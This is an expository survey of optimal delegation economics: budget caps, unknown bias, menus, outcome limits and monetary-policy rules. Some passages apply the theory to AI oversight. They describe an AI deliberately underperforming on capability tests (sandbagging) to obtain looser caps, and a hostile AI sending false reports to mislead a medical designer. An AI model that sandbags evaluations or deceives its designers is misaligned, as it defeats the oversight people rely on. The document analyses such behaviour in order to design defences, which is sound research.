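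McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, also assume that the principal knows only the range, and maximise its worst-case payoff. With a constant bias, their solution has the same average action, but they describe it as a lottery for each reported state. *Delegation without Priors*, which they wrote with four others, shows that random permitted sets can achieve the same result.

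*Delegation without Priors* also considers a bias that grows or shrinks with the state. If the bias is small at low needs and grows, the best rule has up to three regions. At low needs it gives the manager what she wants, because the disagreement is too small to threaten the guarantee. In the middle it assigns a different lottery to each report, and at the top it assigns the same lottery to all reports. If the bias is also linear in the state and small enough at the bottom, a random cap reappears, and the best rule is an interval with a fixed floor, a random ceiling and no gap.

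McGovern and colleagues find that when the two parties agree at one state and the agent reacts too little on either side of it, the best rule uses the most randomness near the point of agreement. If the outcome there were certain, it would attract agents in more extreme states, whom the principal wants to take more extreme actions.

With needs between 0 and 1 and b = 0.25, the rules compare as follows.

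| What headquarters knows | Best rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Needs are uniform | Cap of 0.75 | 0.0417 expected |
| Average need is 0.5 (Jia) | Random cap between 0.5 and 1 | 0.0540 at worst |
| Average need is 0.5, no lotteries (Jia) | Any cap of 0.75 or more | 0.0625 at worst |
| Range only (*Delegation without Priors*; McGovern and colleagues) | Default of 0.244, gap up to 0.256, random interval above | 0.0594 at worst |
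| Range only, no lotteries (*Delegation without Priors*) | No limit | 0.0625 at worst |

The gain from the elaborate rule in the fourth row is about 5 per cent of the loss under full freedom, and the gap is only about $12,000 wide. At b = 0.1 the gain is about 0.01 per cent. If the agent is well aligned and the principal knows only the range, giving the agent full freedom is nearly as good as any other rule. The lotteries are worth using when the bias is large.

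Lotteries over caps are also awkward to use. Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon, but notes that banks have randomised extensions of credit lines and that request procedures could vary the approval ceiling by a lottery announced in advance.

### Several decisions at once

An agent often makes more than one decision, or a decision with more than one part. Kleiner's work on multidimensional delegation describes in general what the principal can achieve. Suppose both parties have squared losses, and write t for the vector of actions the agent would most like. After adding |t|² to her payoff, which changes none of her choices, any permitted action a is worth 2t·a − |a|² to her. This is linear in t, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so her payoff under any rule is convex in t. It also cannot exceed what complete freedom would give her. Kleiner shows the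 converse, that any payoff function with these two properties comes from some incentive-compatible rule, possibly one that uses chance. Kleiner also gives conditions under which the best permitted set is convex, which is the multidimensional counterpart of an interval.

Separate caps are only one kind of convex set. McGovern and colleagues report that Frankel (2016) studied several decisions with squared losses and independent, normally distributed states. In that setting, the best permitted set constrains a weighted sum of the actions.

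Suppose a manager runs two projects whose needs are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $100,000. She wants $50,000 more than each project needs. With no limit, the expected loss over both projects is 0.0050. The best separate caps, about $663,000 each, reduce it only to 0.0048, while a single cap of about $1.14 million on the total reduces it to 0.0042. Her bias inflates the total but not the difference between the projects, so headquarters has no reason to interfere with how she divides the money, as separate caps do. One cap is still enough here if it applies to the total, because it leaves that division to her.

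A single cap stops being enough when the agent's biases differ across decisions. Anesi and Seidmann describe a model by Koessler and Martimort in which a single state governs two decisions and the agent is more biased on one than on the other. The best rule distorts both decisions, and the agent never gets her preferred action on either. Suppose a manager favours project A over project B while headquarters wants to treat them equally. Headquarters can then offer a larger total only to a manager who accepts a more equal split. The manager values the unequal split and headquarters does not, so giving it up works much like a payment.

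In delegated contracting, the agent's decision is a contract with an outsider that sets both a price and a quantity. Suppose an official buys q units from a supplier for a total price p, and favours the supplier because she values its profit. If each unit costs the supplier c, that profit is p − cq. Capping the profit she can give the supplier at k therefore means capping the total price at k + cq for each quantity q. The resulting price schedule covers every possible order, but headquarters sets only one number, k, and must know c to calculate the schedule.

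Capping a total is better than capping each project separately only if the projects' needs are at least partly independent. McGovern and colleagues consider a principal who knows nothing about how the states are distributed or how they move together. They prove that treating each decision separately gives the best guarantee if each party's preferences are the same for every decision, or differ only by a relabelling of states and a rescaling of actions. In the worst case, every project has the same need, so there is nothing to trade off between projects and a cap on the total does exactly what two equal separate caps do.

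## When the agent's bias is also unknown

Headquarters may know what projects usually need but little about the manager it has just appointed. She might pad her budgets a little or seek far more money than her projects need. Her *type*, meaning everything she privately knows when she faces the rule, now includes her bias.

Suppose her bias is $100,000 or $400,000 with equal probability, and is unrelated to the project's need, which is again uniform between zero and $1 million. If headquarters knew her bias b, it would set the usual cap of 1 − b, which is $900,000 for the first manager and $600,000 for the second. (The figures in this two-manager example are an original calculation and do not come from a published paper.)

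### One cap for both managers

For a known bias, the slope of the expected loss as the cap ā rises is b² − (1 − ā)². If headquarters does not know b, it averages this slope over the possible biases, which replaces b² with E[b²], the average squared bias. The best common cap is therefore

ā = 1 − √E[b²].

Here E[b²] is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085, so the cap is about $708,000 and the expected loss is 0.0468. If headquarters knew each manager's bias, the expected loss would be 0.0417, so not knowing it raises the loss by about 12 per cent.

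| Rule | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps of 0.9 and 0.6, if headquarters knew each bias | 0.0087 | 0.0747 | 0.0417 |
| Common cap of 0.708 | 0.0147 | 0.0789 | 0.0468 |
| Common cap of 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.1017 | 0.0552 |
| One fixed budget of 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| No limit | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.0850 |

The common cap is tighter than the $750,000 that would suit a manager with the average bias of $250,000. The average is taken only over cases in which the cap binds. The cap binds on the more biased manager in 69 per cent of states and on the less biased one in 39 per cent, so the larger bias has more effect on where the cap should be.

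If the principal can only choose whether to delegate at all, the last two rows are the only options. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study this simpler problem for an AI system whose values are uncertain in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They find that a principal would be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the principal would agree with the system's ranking of the options after learning its beliefs and values. For one particular kind of decision, delegation can be worthwhile despite considerable misalignment if the system is better informed or has better options. In the budget example, a headquarters that could only delegate fully or not at all would narrowly prefer to dictate the budget. A cap reduces the loss by 44 per cent compared with dictating.

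### Why a menu of caps collapses

Headquarters could try to discover the bias by offering two contracts, one with a cap of $600,000 and one with a cap of $900,000, hoping each manager takes the one meant for her. Both will take the $900,000 cap, because it permits everything the other permits and more. The expected loss is then 0.0552, which is worse than under the common cap. Asking the manager to state her bias also fails, because admitting to a large bias would bring a tighter cap. Every upward-biased manager picks the loosest cap on any menu, so the menu is equivalent to a single cap.

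A menu of contracts can do more than a single permitted set only if the manager chooses her contract before she learns the project's need. If she already knew the need, the menu would be equivalent to a single permitted set containing every budget from every contract.

Floors make it possible to separate the managers. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, gives an example with the same two biases. One contract permits budgets from $300,000 to $500,000, and the other permits $800,000 to $900,000. The less biased manager takes the lower range. The more biased one takes the higher range, because she wants at least $400,000 even for a project that needs nothing. Headquarters can tell the managers apart by their choices, but the higher ceiling goes to the manager it would most like to restrain. The expected loss is 0.12, well above the loss from dictating a budget.

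Tanner proves that no menu of intervals beats a single cap. The argument has three steps.

1. If each manager prefers her own interval to the others, the ceilings must rise with bias, because a more biased manager cares more about high budgets.
2. Headquarters does at least as well if it lowers each floor to the smallest budget that manager would ever want. A higher floor only forces her to spend more when the need is small.
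3. Headquarters wants the ceilings to fall with bias. There is therefore a common ceiling that brings no manager's limit further from headquarters' ideal for her, and brings at least one closer.

For example, if the ceilings were $650,000 and $850,000, a common ceiling of $700,000 would move the first up towards $900,000 and the second down towards $600,000.

### Gaps that separate the managers

Headquarters can also make a contract with a high ceiling less attractive by leaving out some budgets in the middle. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much both parties dislike large misses. In Tanner's model, each party's loss is the size of the miss raised to a power ℓ. Setting ℓ = 2 gives the usual squared loss, and a higher ℓ makes large misses relatively worse, which economists describe as the principal's utility being more concave. The need is uniformly distributed, and the model allows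 any number of possible biases with any probabilities.

If ℓ is 2 or more, Tanner finds that one common cap is at least as good as any menu of permitted sets, with or without gaps. If ℓ is at least 1 but below 2, and every possible bias is below one half, a menu in which some contracts have gaps does better than one common cap.

Take ℓ = 1, so that a miss twice as large is exactly twice as bad, and keep the two biases of 0.1 and 0.4. The best common cap is then 1 minus the average bias, or $750,000, with an expected loss of 0.1763. Headquarters can improve on it by offering two contracts:

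- any budget from $100,000 to $400,000 or from $600,000 to $750,000;
- any budget from $400,000 to $735,000.

The more biased manager never wants less than $400,000, so she loses nothing from the second contract's floor. She would gain 0.0099 from the first contract's slightly higher ceiling but lose 0.0100 from its gap, so she takes the second. The less biased manager would lose 0.045 from the second contract's floor but loses only 0.01 from the first contract's gap, so she takes the first. The less biased manager therefore ends up with more extreme choices than the more biased one.

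The gap costs headquarters nothing, because with ℓ = 1 the downward and upward shifts in the less biased manager's spending cancel. Headquarters gains because the more biased manager now has a lower ceiling. But the gain is small, since the expected loss falls only to 0.1752, or by about 0.6 per cent. (Tanner illustrates the point with the same biases but gives the best common cap as $700,000. The paper's own formula for a known bias, averaged over the two managers, gives $750,000, and the menu above is adjusted accordingly.)

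The dividing line is ℓ = 2 because a small gap affects the two parties differently. Without the gap, a manager whose favourite budget lies inside it would get exactly that budget. With a gap of width g, she misses it by up to g/2, and her expected loss rises in proportion to g^(ℓ+1). Headquarters was already missing its own favourite budget by b in those states, and the gap only spreads its misses on either side of b, which raises its loss in proportion to g³ or not at all. When ℓ is below 2 and g is small, g^(ℓ+1) is much larger than g³, so a small gap strongly deters the manager while adding little to headquarters' loss. At ℓ = 2 the two added losses are equal. For example, the $200,000 gap considered earlier adds 0.0033 to each party's loss in the affected states.

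For ℓ of 2 or more, Tanner shows how to replace any contract that has a gap. Headquarters fills the gap and then lowers the ceiling until the manager is exactly as well off as before. Headquarters gains at least as much as she does from filling the gap, and it loses less than she does from the lower ceiling because it prefers lower budgets. More biased managers like the new contract less than the old one, so none of them switches to it. In Tanner's example, a manager with a bias of $200,000 may choose any budget from $200,000 to $300,000, or exactly $1 million. The replacement lets her choose any budget from $200,000 to about $746,000, and headquarters' expected loss from her falls from 0.063 to 0.030. After such replacements only intervals remain, and a single cap is better for headquarters than any menu of intervals.

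Bergemann and colleagues reach the same conclusion for squared losses. Their proof covers any distribution of upward biases for which the formula gives a cap at least as high as the largest possible bias.

These results concern an agent who knows her bias early but has no early information about the state. Tanner contrasts this with Kováč and Krähmer's work on sequential delegation, where a menu can help because agents differ in what they know about the state when they choose from it.

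### Capability that an agent can hide but not fake

The more biased manager could pass for the less biased one because the model let any manager claim any bias. Bergemann and colleagues limit what the agent can claim in their model of an AI system whose capability is private. Capability, written c, is the largest action the system can take. The designer tests the system and sets a cap that depends on the score. The system can underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, but it cannot score above its true capability. Its bias, b(c), never exceeds one half and is a known function of its capability, so a designer who knew the capability would also know the bias.

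If capability were known, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b(c). When capability is private, a schedule of caps induces honest performance only if the cap never falls as the score rises. If a lower score brought a looser cap, a more capable system could get that cap by underperforming.

In the two-bias example, suppose two systems are equally likely, one able to take actions up to 0.9 and the other up to 1.

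If the more capable system has the smaller bias, 0.1, the designer can set a cap of 0.9 after a high score and 0.6 after a low one. The more capable system gains nothing by underperforming, and the less capable one cannot get the high score. The expected loss is 0.0417, the same as if the designer knew each bias.

If the more capable system has the larger bias of 0.4, the designer would like to give it the tighter cap, but it would then underperform on the test to get the looser one. The best schedule therefore gives both systems the same cap of 0.708, with an expected loss of 0.0468. The test eliminates the loss from not knowing the bias when the more capable system has the smaller bias, but does not reduce it here.

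Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias falls as capability rises, the evaluated caps match what the designer would set for known types. If bias rises with capability, one common cap does as well as any schedule of evaluated caps. When that cap binds, it satisfies

a* = 1 − √E[b² | c > a*].

The average covers only systems capable of going beyond a*, because the others reach their own limit first.

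Bias may also rise over one range of capability and fall over another. The designer then fits a curve z(c) that never rises as closely as possible to the squared bias, subject to the limit that capability puts on each system's actions. The cap after a score of c is 1 − √z(c). In one example, bias is 0.08 for the least and most capable systems and 0.48 for those in the middle. Systems in the middle range share a cap, and the most capable ones get a looser cap because proving their capability also proves their low bias.

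For this result, Bergemann and colleagues let the designer choose only among caps. They acknowledge that other permitted sets sometimes do better, although caps came close to the best in their simulations. The result also requires capability to determine bias exactly. Whether the test is useful at all depends on whether this holds for real AI systems, which is an empirical question, because in this model capability affects the designer's choice of cap only through bias and the system's own upper limit.

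### Average bias and uncertainty about it

When a test cannot separate the types, the designer may still be able to change the distribution of bias. Bergemann and colleagues compare training processes that make a system less biased on average with processes that make its bias more predictable. Here they assume that every system can take any action and claim any bias, which makes a single cap best.

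Let b̄ be the average bias and σ² its variance, so that E[b²] = b̄² + σ². With no limit on the system, the expected loss is exactly b̄² + σ², and reducing either term by the same amount is equally valuable. The best cap, 1 − √(b̄² + σ²), depends on the same sum. But the loss under that cap is

(b̄² + σ²) − ⅔(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − ⅔E[b³],

and the last term makes the two kinds of improvement differ in value.

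If the biases are spread symmetrically around their average b̄, a small increase in variance changes the loss at the rate ā − 2b̄, where ā is the best cap. More uncertainty therefore increases the loss when the cap is more than twice the average bias and reduces it when the cap is less. In the original example, the cap of 0.708 is more than twice the average bias of 0.25, so uncertainty increases the loss. When the average bias is above one third, the cap is always less than twice the average, so more uncertainty reduces the loss.

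Suppose headquarters knows that every manager has a bias of $400,000. Its best cap is $600,000 and its expected loss is 0.0747. If the bias is instead equally likely to be $300,000 or $500,000, the best cap is about $588,000 and the expected loss falls to 0.0726. The loss is 0.016 lower with the less biased manager than with one whose bias is $400,000, but only 0.012 higher with the more biased manager, because the cap already restrains her in most states.

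If headquarters could find out which manager it had in the varied group, it could set separate caps and reduce its expected loss further, to 0.0687. The comparison between the uniform and varied groups therefore does not show that headquarters benefits from ignorance, because the two groups contain different managers. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a low variance in bias with the average held fixed. Investigating a particular system would also show whether its bias was above or below that average, and a designer who sets the cap afterwards cannot be worse off for knowing this.

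They also find that lower average bias and lower variance are complements, meaning that reducing either makes reducing the other more valuable. A less biased system gets a looser cap and so has more freedom, which makes its predictability more important.

Whether the designer can set a cap also affects which training process is best. In the paper's numerical illustration, processes that lower the average bias raise the uncertainty about it. A designer who gives the system full freedom chooses a process with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A designer who can set the best cap chooses one with an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. This designer accepts more uncertainty because the cap limits the damage from a very biased system.

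### Guarding against the worst agent

These calculations need probabilities for the possible biases. *Delegation without Priors* covers a principal who knows only that the bias lies between zero and some maximum, and who has no probabilities for the state either. The principal gets the best guarantee from the random rule that would be best if the agent were known to have the maximum bias. This guarantee holds even if the bias and the state are related in some unknown way.

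With a maximum bias of $400,000, that rule has a default budget of about $355,000 and keeps the expected loss to 0.126 or less, compared with 0.16 under full freedom. But the default is also the lowest budget permitted. A manager with a bias of $100,000 whose project needs nothing would spend $100,000 under full freedom, for a loss of 0.01, while under the rule she has to spend $355,000. Headquarters can avoid this by also permitting every budget below the default. A manager with the maximum bias never wants less than $400,000, so the additional options do not change her choices, and less biased managers use them only to spend less. The expected loss is still at most 0.126.

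Even the most biased of these managers wants a larger budget for a project that needs more, so her freedom is somewhat useful to headquarters. A hostile agent would use the same freedom to do damage. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study an AI system whose aims either match the designer's or are exactly opposite, and the designer does not know which. In their medical example, the designer gains 1 from treating a patient who needs treatment, loses 1 from treating a patient who does not, and gets zero from leaving a patient untreated.

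The designer makes the final decision and controls only which patient attributes the AI sees. The AI reports how those attributes relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half the patients need treatment. The report may be false, but it must be consistent with what the designer already knows, such as how common each attribute is and what share of patients need treatment overall.

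Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the designer reveals one attribute, which 10 per cent of patients have. A hostile AI can cause at most those 10 per cent to be mistreated. To get the other 90 per cent treated, it would have to report that at least half of them needed treatment. That would be at least 45 per cent of all patients, which contradicts the known 30 per cent. The designer's worst payoff is therefore −0.1. The best is +0.1, if the patients with the attribute all need treatment and the AI reports this truthfully.

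This is also a cap, but on the share of patients whose treatment the AI can influence. Each increase in the cap, up to 30 per cent, raises the best payoff and lowers the worst by the same amount. A designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should therefore reveal nothing, and one who gives it less than half should allow the full 30 per cent. The weight can be read as the probability that the AI is hostile.

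The bound is weaker when between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment. If 40 per cent need it and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, a hostile AI can report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. If in fact everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does, the designer mistreats 60 per cent of all patients.

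When 40 per cent of patients need treatment, an attribute that isolates just under 20 per cent of all patients prevents this. Half of the remaining patients would be more than 40 per cent of the total, so a report that at least half of them needed treatment would again exceed the known total. This intermediate limit is best when the worst case has between one third and one half of the weight.

Fudenberg and Liang's guarantee holds without an estimate of the AI's bias, but it requires accurate data on how many patients need treatment. If the true share in the first example were unknown and a report of 45 per cent were believable, a hostile AI could get the other 90 per cent of patients treated as well.

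## Capping the action or capping the outcome

So far, headquarters has limited how much the manager spends. If it could observe how much she spends beyond what the project needs, it could limit that excess instead. Suppose an auditor visits each finished project and works out exactly how much of the budget the project did not need. The auditor's figure is

y = a − θ,

the budget minus the need. Headquarters still does not know the need when the manager chooses her budget. Even so, a single cap on y achieves the full-information optimum, which no rule based on the budget alone can do in the standard model.

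Governments also choose between limiting actions and limiting outcomes. Halac and Yared (2018) point out in *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* that some US states restrict tax rates and spending while others restrict the deficit. Environmental regulators can require particular equipment or set a maximum rate of emissions.

### A cap on the excess

Written in terms of the excess, the manager's loss is (y − b)². She knows θ, so she can produce any excess she likes by choosing a = θ + y, and without a limit she would choose y = b. If headquarters forbids any y above zero, she takes the permitted value closest to b, which is zero. Her budget then equals θ in every state, and headquarters loses nothing. (This derivation is original, but Halac and Yared's model gives the same result in the limiting case of a perfectly informed agent.)

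The cap does not depend on the bias b and works equally well for a manager who wants $10,000 too much and one who wants $400,000 too much. Headquarters does not need to know the bias or how likely each need is. By comparison, even if headquarters knows both, the best cap on the budget leaves an expected loss of 0.0417 when b is 0.25.

The manager can no longer gain by exaggerating the need, because the auditor would find the difference as excess. In effect, the cap on y sets a separate budget limit for each possible need, and headquarters can announce it without knowing the true need.

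### What the outcome cap depends on

The result assumes that headquarters knows the direction of the bias and can enforce the cap, that the manager knows the need, and that the auditor makes no mistakes.

A manager who is too frugal has a negative b and chooses an excess below zero, so the cap never binds on her. If a manager's bias is equally likely to be $250,000 upwards or downwards, the cap only halves the expected loss, from 0.0625 to 0.0313. Headquarters can fix this by adding a floor at zero, which leaves y = 0 as the only permitted outcome. This works for a bias in either direction if the measure is exact. With a noisy measure, the manager's target may depend on her bias, and Halac and Yared leave that case open.

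A cap on an outcome is harder to enforce than a cap on a budget. Headquarters can refuse to release more than $750,000, but it learns that the outcome exceeded the cap only after the manager has spent the money, so it has to deter her with a penalty. Keeping to y = 0 lowers her payoff by b² compared with taking what she wants, so the penalty must be at least b², which is 0.0625 when b is 0.25. The same cap therefore works only for managers whose bias is small enough for the penalty to deter. Halac and Yared also describe an inflation cap that a central bank sometimes breaks when political pressure is high.

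If the manager does not know the need, the cap can do more harm than her bias. Suppose she knows only that the need lies between zero and $1 million, and the penalty for any excess is very severe. She chooses a budget of zero because no other budget is sure to avoid an excess. Headquarters' expected loss is then 0.333, four times the loss from a fixed budget of $500,000.

Small, bounded errors are easier to deal with. If the manager's forecast is never off by more than $50,000, a cap of zero leads her to budget $50,000 less than she forecasts. Headquarters can raise the cap to $50,000 so that she budgets exactly what she forecasts, which is the best use of what she knows. The same adjustment works if the auditor's error is never more than $50,000.

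This adjustment is not available when errors have no upper limit. Suppose the auditor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, the manager's bias is $250,000, and headquarters can impose a penalty that lowers its own payoff and the manager's by 0.5 each. If headquarters penalises every positive reading, she underspends by about $94,000 to protect herself. Headquarters still has to penalise her on about 3 per cent of projects, and its expected loss is 0.024.

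The best threshold for the auditor's reading is about $128,000. The manager then overspends by about $24,000, and headquarters penalises her on slightly under 2 per cent of projects. Its expected loss is 0.0098, nearly all of it from the penalties. This is less than a quarter of its loss under the best cap on the budget. With these numbers, the budget cap becomes the better rule only when the standard deviation of the auditor's error exceeds about $210,000. (These figures apply Halac and Yared's formula for the best threshold, explained below, to the budget example.)

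### Instruments and targets in monetary policy

A central bank directly sets an *instrument*, such as an interest rate, to try to achieve a *target*, such as a rate of inflation. The Taylor rule is an instrument rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from current inflation and economic activity. Under inflation targeting, the bank chooses the interest rate itself and is accountable for the inflation that follows.

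*Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules* (Halac and Yared, 2022) compares the two kinds of rule in a New Keynesian model, where prices adjust slowly. The 2018 version reaches the same main conclusions using squared losses, which make the reasoning easier to follow.

In that version, the central bank is the agent and society is the principal. The bank chooses how expansionary to make its policy, written µ. Inflation, measured from the rate that society prefers, is

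π = µ − θ,

where θ is the amount of slack in the economy. More slack calls for more expansion. Society loses π²/2 and the bank loses (π − α)²/2, so α is the bank's bias towards inflation.

Unlike the manager, who knows the state exactly, the bank sees only a noisy signal of it. The signal is equally likely to be −Δ or Δ, and the true slack is normally distributed around it with standard deviation σ, so a smaller σ means more precise information. Society later observes the policy and the inflation rate but cannot tell which signal the bank saw, because any amount of slack is possible after either one.

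The bias can arise even if the bank shares society's goals. In one extension of the model, output rises when inflation exceeds what people expected, so once people have formed their expectations, the bank is tempted to push inflation a little above them. Society gains nothing from this on average, because people anticipate what the bank will do.

Society cannot pay or fine the bank, but it can impose sanctions or replace the bank's leadership. By assumption, these punishments hurt society and the bank equally. If they hurt only the bank, society could remove the effect of the bias under either kind of rule without any loss to itself.

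#### The best rule on the instrument

Halac and Yared assume that the bias is large compared with the difference between the two signals (α ≥ 2Δ). After the low signal, the bank then wants at least as much expansion as society would want after the high one. The best instrument rule caps the policy at µ = 0, which suits the average amount of slack, and imposes the worst punishment if the bank exceeds the cap. The bank chooses zero after both signals, so society never has to carry out the punishment and loses nothing by making it harsh.

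Society could allow more expansion after the high signal. But it would have to attach a punishment to the higher setting, or the bank would choose that setting after the low signal too. Halac and Yared prove that this punishment harms society more than the flexibility helps it.

When the signal can take any value, the best instrument rule resembles the manager's cap. The bank sets the policy it wants after low signals and stays at the cap after somewhat higher ones. After the highest signals, it exceeds the cap and accepts the punishment.

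#### The best rule on the target

If punishment depends only on inflation, the bank chooses µ = s + κ, where s is its signal and κ is the average inflation it aims for, which is the same after either signal. Society wants to bring κ down from α, but punishing the bank also harms society, so it should punish only at the inflation levels where punishment deters the most relative to the harm it does.

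When the bank aims slightly higher, high inflation becomes more likely and low inflation less likely. The proportional change in the likelihood of an inflation rate π is (π − κ)/σ², which rises with π. A punishment at a high inflation rate therefore deters the bank more, for the same expected cost, than one at a lower rate. Society does best to concentrate its punishment on the highest rates, which leads to a threshold π*, with no punishment below it and the worst punishment above. The best threshold is

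π* = κ + σ²/κ.

The bank's aim κ solves α − κ = (P/σ) φ(σ/κ), where P is each side's loss from the worst punishment and φ is the standard normal density. The left side is what the bank gains from slightly more inflation, and the right side is the increase in its expected punishment.

Society could push κ down to zero but leaves it positive, because the last small reduction in average inflation would bring little benefit and require more frequent punishment. The threshold also has to be above κ, because society would punish the bank half the time if the two were equal.

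#### Why precise information favours the target

Suppose the bank wants inflation 1 percentage point higher than society does, and the slack has an overall standard deviation of 0.5. Let P be 2.5, a loss to each side equal to that from missing its preferred inflation rate by about 2.2 points. The formulas then give these results.

| σ | Share of the variation in slack that the bank foresees | Inflation threshold | Average inflation | Chance of punishment | Loss under target rule | Loss under instrument rule |
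|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.10 | 96% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 0.044 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 84% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 3.2% | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.58 | 0.14 | 4.0% | 0.141 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0% | 1.08 | 0.34 | 6.9% | 0.354 | 0.125 |

The target rule is better if σ is below about 0.23, meaning the bank foresees at least 79 per cent of the variation in slack.

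The loss under the instrument rule is the same in every row because the bank does not use its information. Under the target rule, the loss rises steadily with σ because a less informed bank misjudges the slack by more, and society has to punish it more often to keep its aim low. A perfectly informed bank can hit the target every time and is never punished, as with the manager and the exact auditor. If the bank has no information, it has no use for discretion, and society does better to fix its policy. The two losses therefore cross exactly once, and the target rule is better if and only if the bank's information is precise enough.

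Halac and Yared show that this conclusion still holds when the signal can take any value. In that case, the instrument rule also improves with better information, but more slowly than the target rule, because the bank does not use its information when it is at the cap. The conclusion also holds if punishment hurts the bank somewhat more than it hurts society.

A larger bias favours the instrument rule, because society then has to punish more often to restrain the bank through a target. A harsher maximum punishment favours the target rule, but in the example the effect is small. If P doubles to 5, the bank still has to foresee about 76 per cent of the variation for the target rule to be better.

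In *The Fed and Interest Rates*, an interview published by Columbia Business School, Yared applies this to central banks. He argues that a credible bank with little political interference should follow an inflation target. A bank under heavy political pressure may do better with an instrument rule such as a fixed exchange rate, which may explain why some emerging economies keep their exchange rates fixed. The model supports this advice only if more independent banks do not have worse information, since a bank with a small bias and poor forecasts might still do better under an instrument rule.

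#### Combining the two

Society can do better if punishment depends on both the policy and the inflation rate. Halac and Yared show that the best combined rule has two limits on the instrument. Society never punishes the bank for a policy below the lower limit and always imposes the worst punishment for one above the upper limit. Between the limits, it punishes the bank only if inflation exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the policy chosen. Society thus relaxes the instrument limit when the bank meets the inflation target.

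In the example with σ = 0.2, society's ideal policy is about −0.46 after the low signal and +0.46 after the high one. These can serve as the two limits, with an inflation threshold of 1.09 for a policy at the upper limit. After the high signal, the bank sets +0.46 and expects zero inflation, so it has almost no chance of reaching the threshold. If it set +0.46 after the low signal, it would expect inflation of 0.92 and face a 20 per cent chance of punishment, just enough to cancel its gain. For most policies between the limits, the threshold has to be lower, or the bank would gain by moving only part of the way to the upper limit. At +0.1, for instance, the threshold can be no higher than about 0.75. With such thresholds, the bank keeps to −0.46 after the low signal.

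Under the combined rule, society's loss falls to about 0.020, compared with 0.105 under the target rule and 0.125 under the instrument rule. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the bank's forecasting errors, which no rule can remove. The combined rule does well here because there are only two possible signals and they are far apart relative to the forecasting error. The proof of the rule's form covers only the two-signal case.

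After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve's policy departed from the Taylor rule while inflation stayed near its target. Halac and Yared note that some policymakers and economists proposed this kind of combined rule at the time. In his interview, Yared suggests that the Federal Reserve should follow a Taylor rule in normal times, with the option to switch to an inflation target in extraordinary ones.

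### Outcomes that headquarters does not measure

The auditor measures exactly what headquarters cares about, but often an agent's action has several consequences and the principal can measure only some of them. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for workers who divide their effort among several tasks. If an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers may neglect the others, and the employer may do better with weaker incentives on the measured tasks.

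A limit on a measured outcome can have the same effect. Suppose the manager can also get extra resources by borrowing staff from other departments, and the auditor does not look at this. Let x be the value of the borrowed time. She wants y + x to equal b, but borrowing is also somewhat inconvenient for her, so her loss is

(y + x − b)² + x²/4.

Headquarters wants both y and x to be zero. Its loss is y² + 4x². A given amount of borrowing adds four times as much to this loss as the same amount of excess spending, because borrowing disrupts other projects.

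With b = 0.25 and no limit, the manager takes the whole $250,000 from her budget and borrows no staff, and headquarters' loss is 0.0625. If headquarters caps y at zero, she borrows $200,000 worth of staff time and the loss rises to 0.16. The auditor reports that every project spent exactly what it needed, so headquarters can't tell from the measured figures that it is worse off.

The best cap allows an excess of about $180,000. The manager then borrows about $56,000 worth of staff time, and headquarters loses 0.045. A limit is still useful because the first few dollars' worth of borrowing does very little harm. But the more harmful the borrowing is and the easier the manager finds it, the looser the cap should be. If borrowing harmed headquarters no more than excess spending did, the loss with a cap at zero would be 0.04, which is lower than the loss with no limit but still far from the full-information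 optimum.

To set the best cap, headquarters has to know that the manager can borrow, how much harm borrowing does and how readily she would do it. The best cap also depends again on her bias, b. An exact measure of one outcome therefore removes the need to know b only if she cannot shift the effects of her bias to something else headquarters cares about.

### How precisely the principal can measure

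Bergemann and colleagues classify rules for an AI agent by how precisely the designer can measure the action and the state. They assume that the designer can use any rewards and prohibitions, so only the measurements limit what the designer can do. They note that a coarse measure, like an incomplete contract, leaves out some distinctions that matter to the designer. The table below restates their classification.

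| | State not measured | State measured roughly | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action not measured** | No useful rule is possible | Rewards for accurate beliefs, judged only against the rough measure | Rewards that draw out the agent's beliefs about the state, but not its preferences or capability |
| **Action measured roughly** | Rewards that distinguish only the actions the measure can tell apart | Rewards that depend on both rough measures | Rough rewards for actions, which can differ from state to state |
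| **Action measured exactly** | Precise rewards or prohibitions for actions, the same in every state | Precise rewards for actions, which vary with the rough measure of the state | A separate reward for every combination of action and state, which achieves the full-information optimum |

The standard delegation problem belongs in the bottom-left cell, since headquarters sees the budget but not the need. It also rules out payments, which this classification allows. With payments and a known bias, the flat charge of 2b per unit described earlier would achieve the full-information optimum without any measure of the state. Measuring the state exactly matters more when the bias is unknown, because headquarters can use the measurement to forbid every budget that differs from the need, whatever the manager prefers.

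In the top row, the designer can reward an agent for an accurate forecast once some evidence about the state arrives. This helps the designer get advice, but it does not restrain an agent that takes the action itself, because the agent can forecast honestly and still act on its bias.

The auditor's figure, y, does not fit into any one cell. A headquarters that sees only y knows neither the budget nor the need, since an excess of $100,000 could come from a budget of $300,000 or one of $900,000. It can still achieve the full-information optimum, because its loss and the manager's both depend only on the difference between the budget and the need. The principal needs a precise measure of the combination of action and state that matters to both parties, which may be easier to obtain than separate precise measures of the action and the state.

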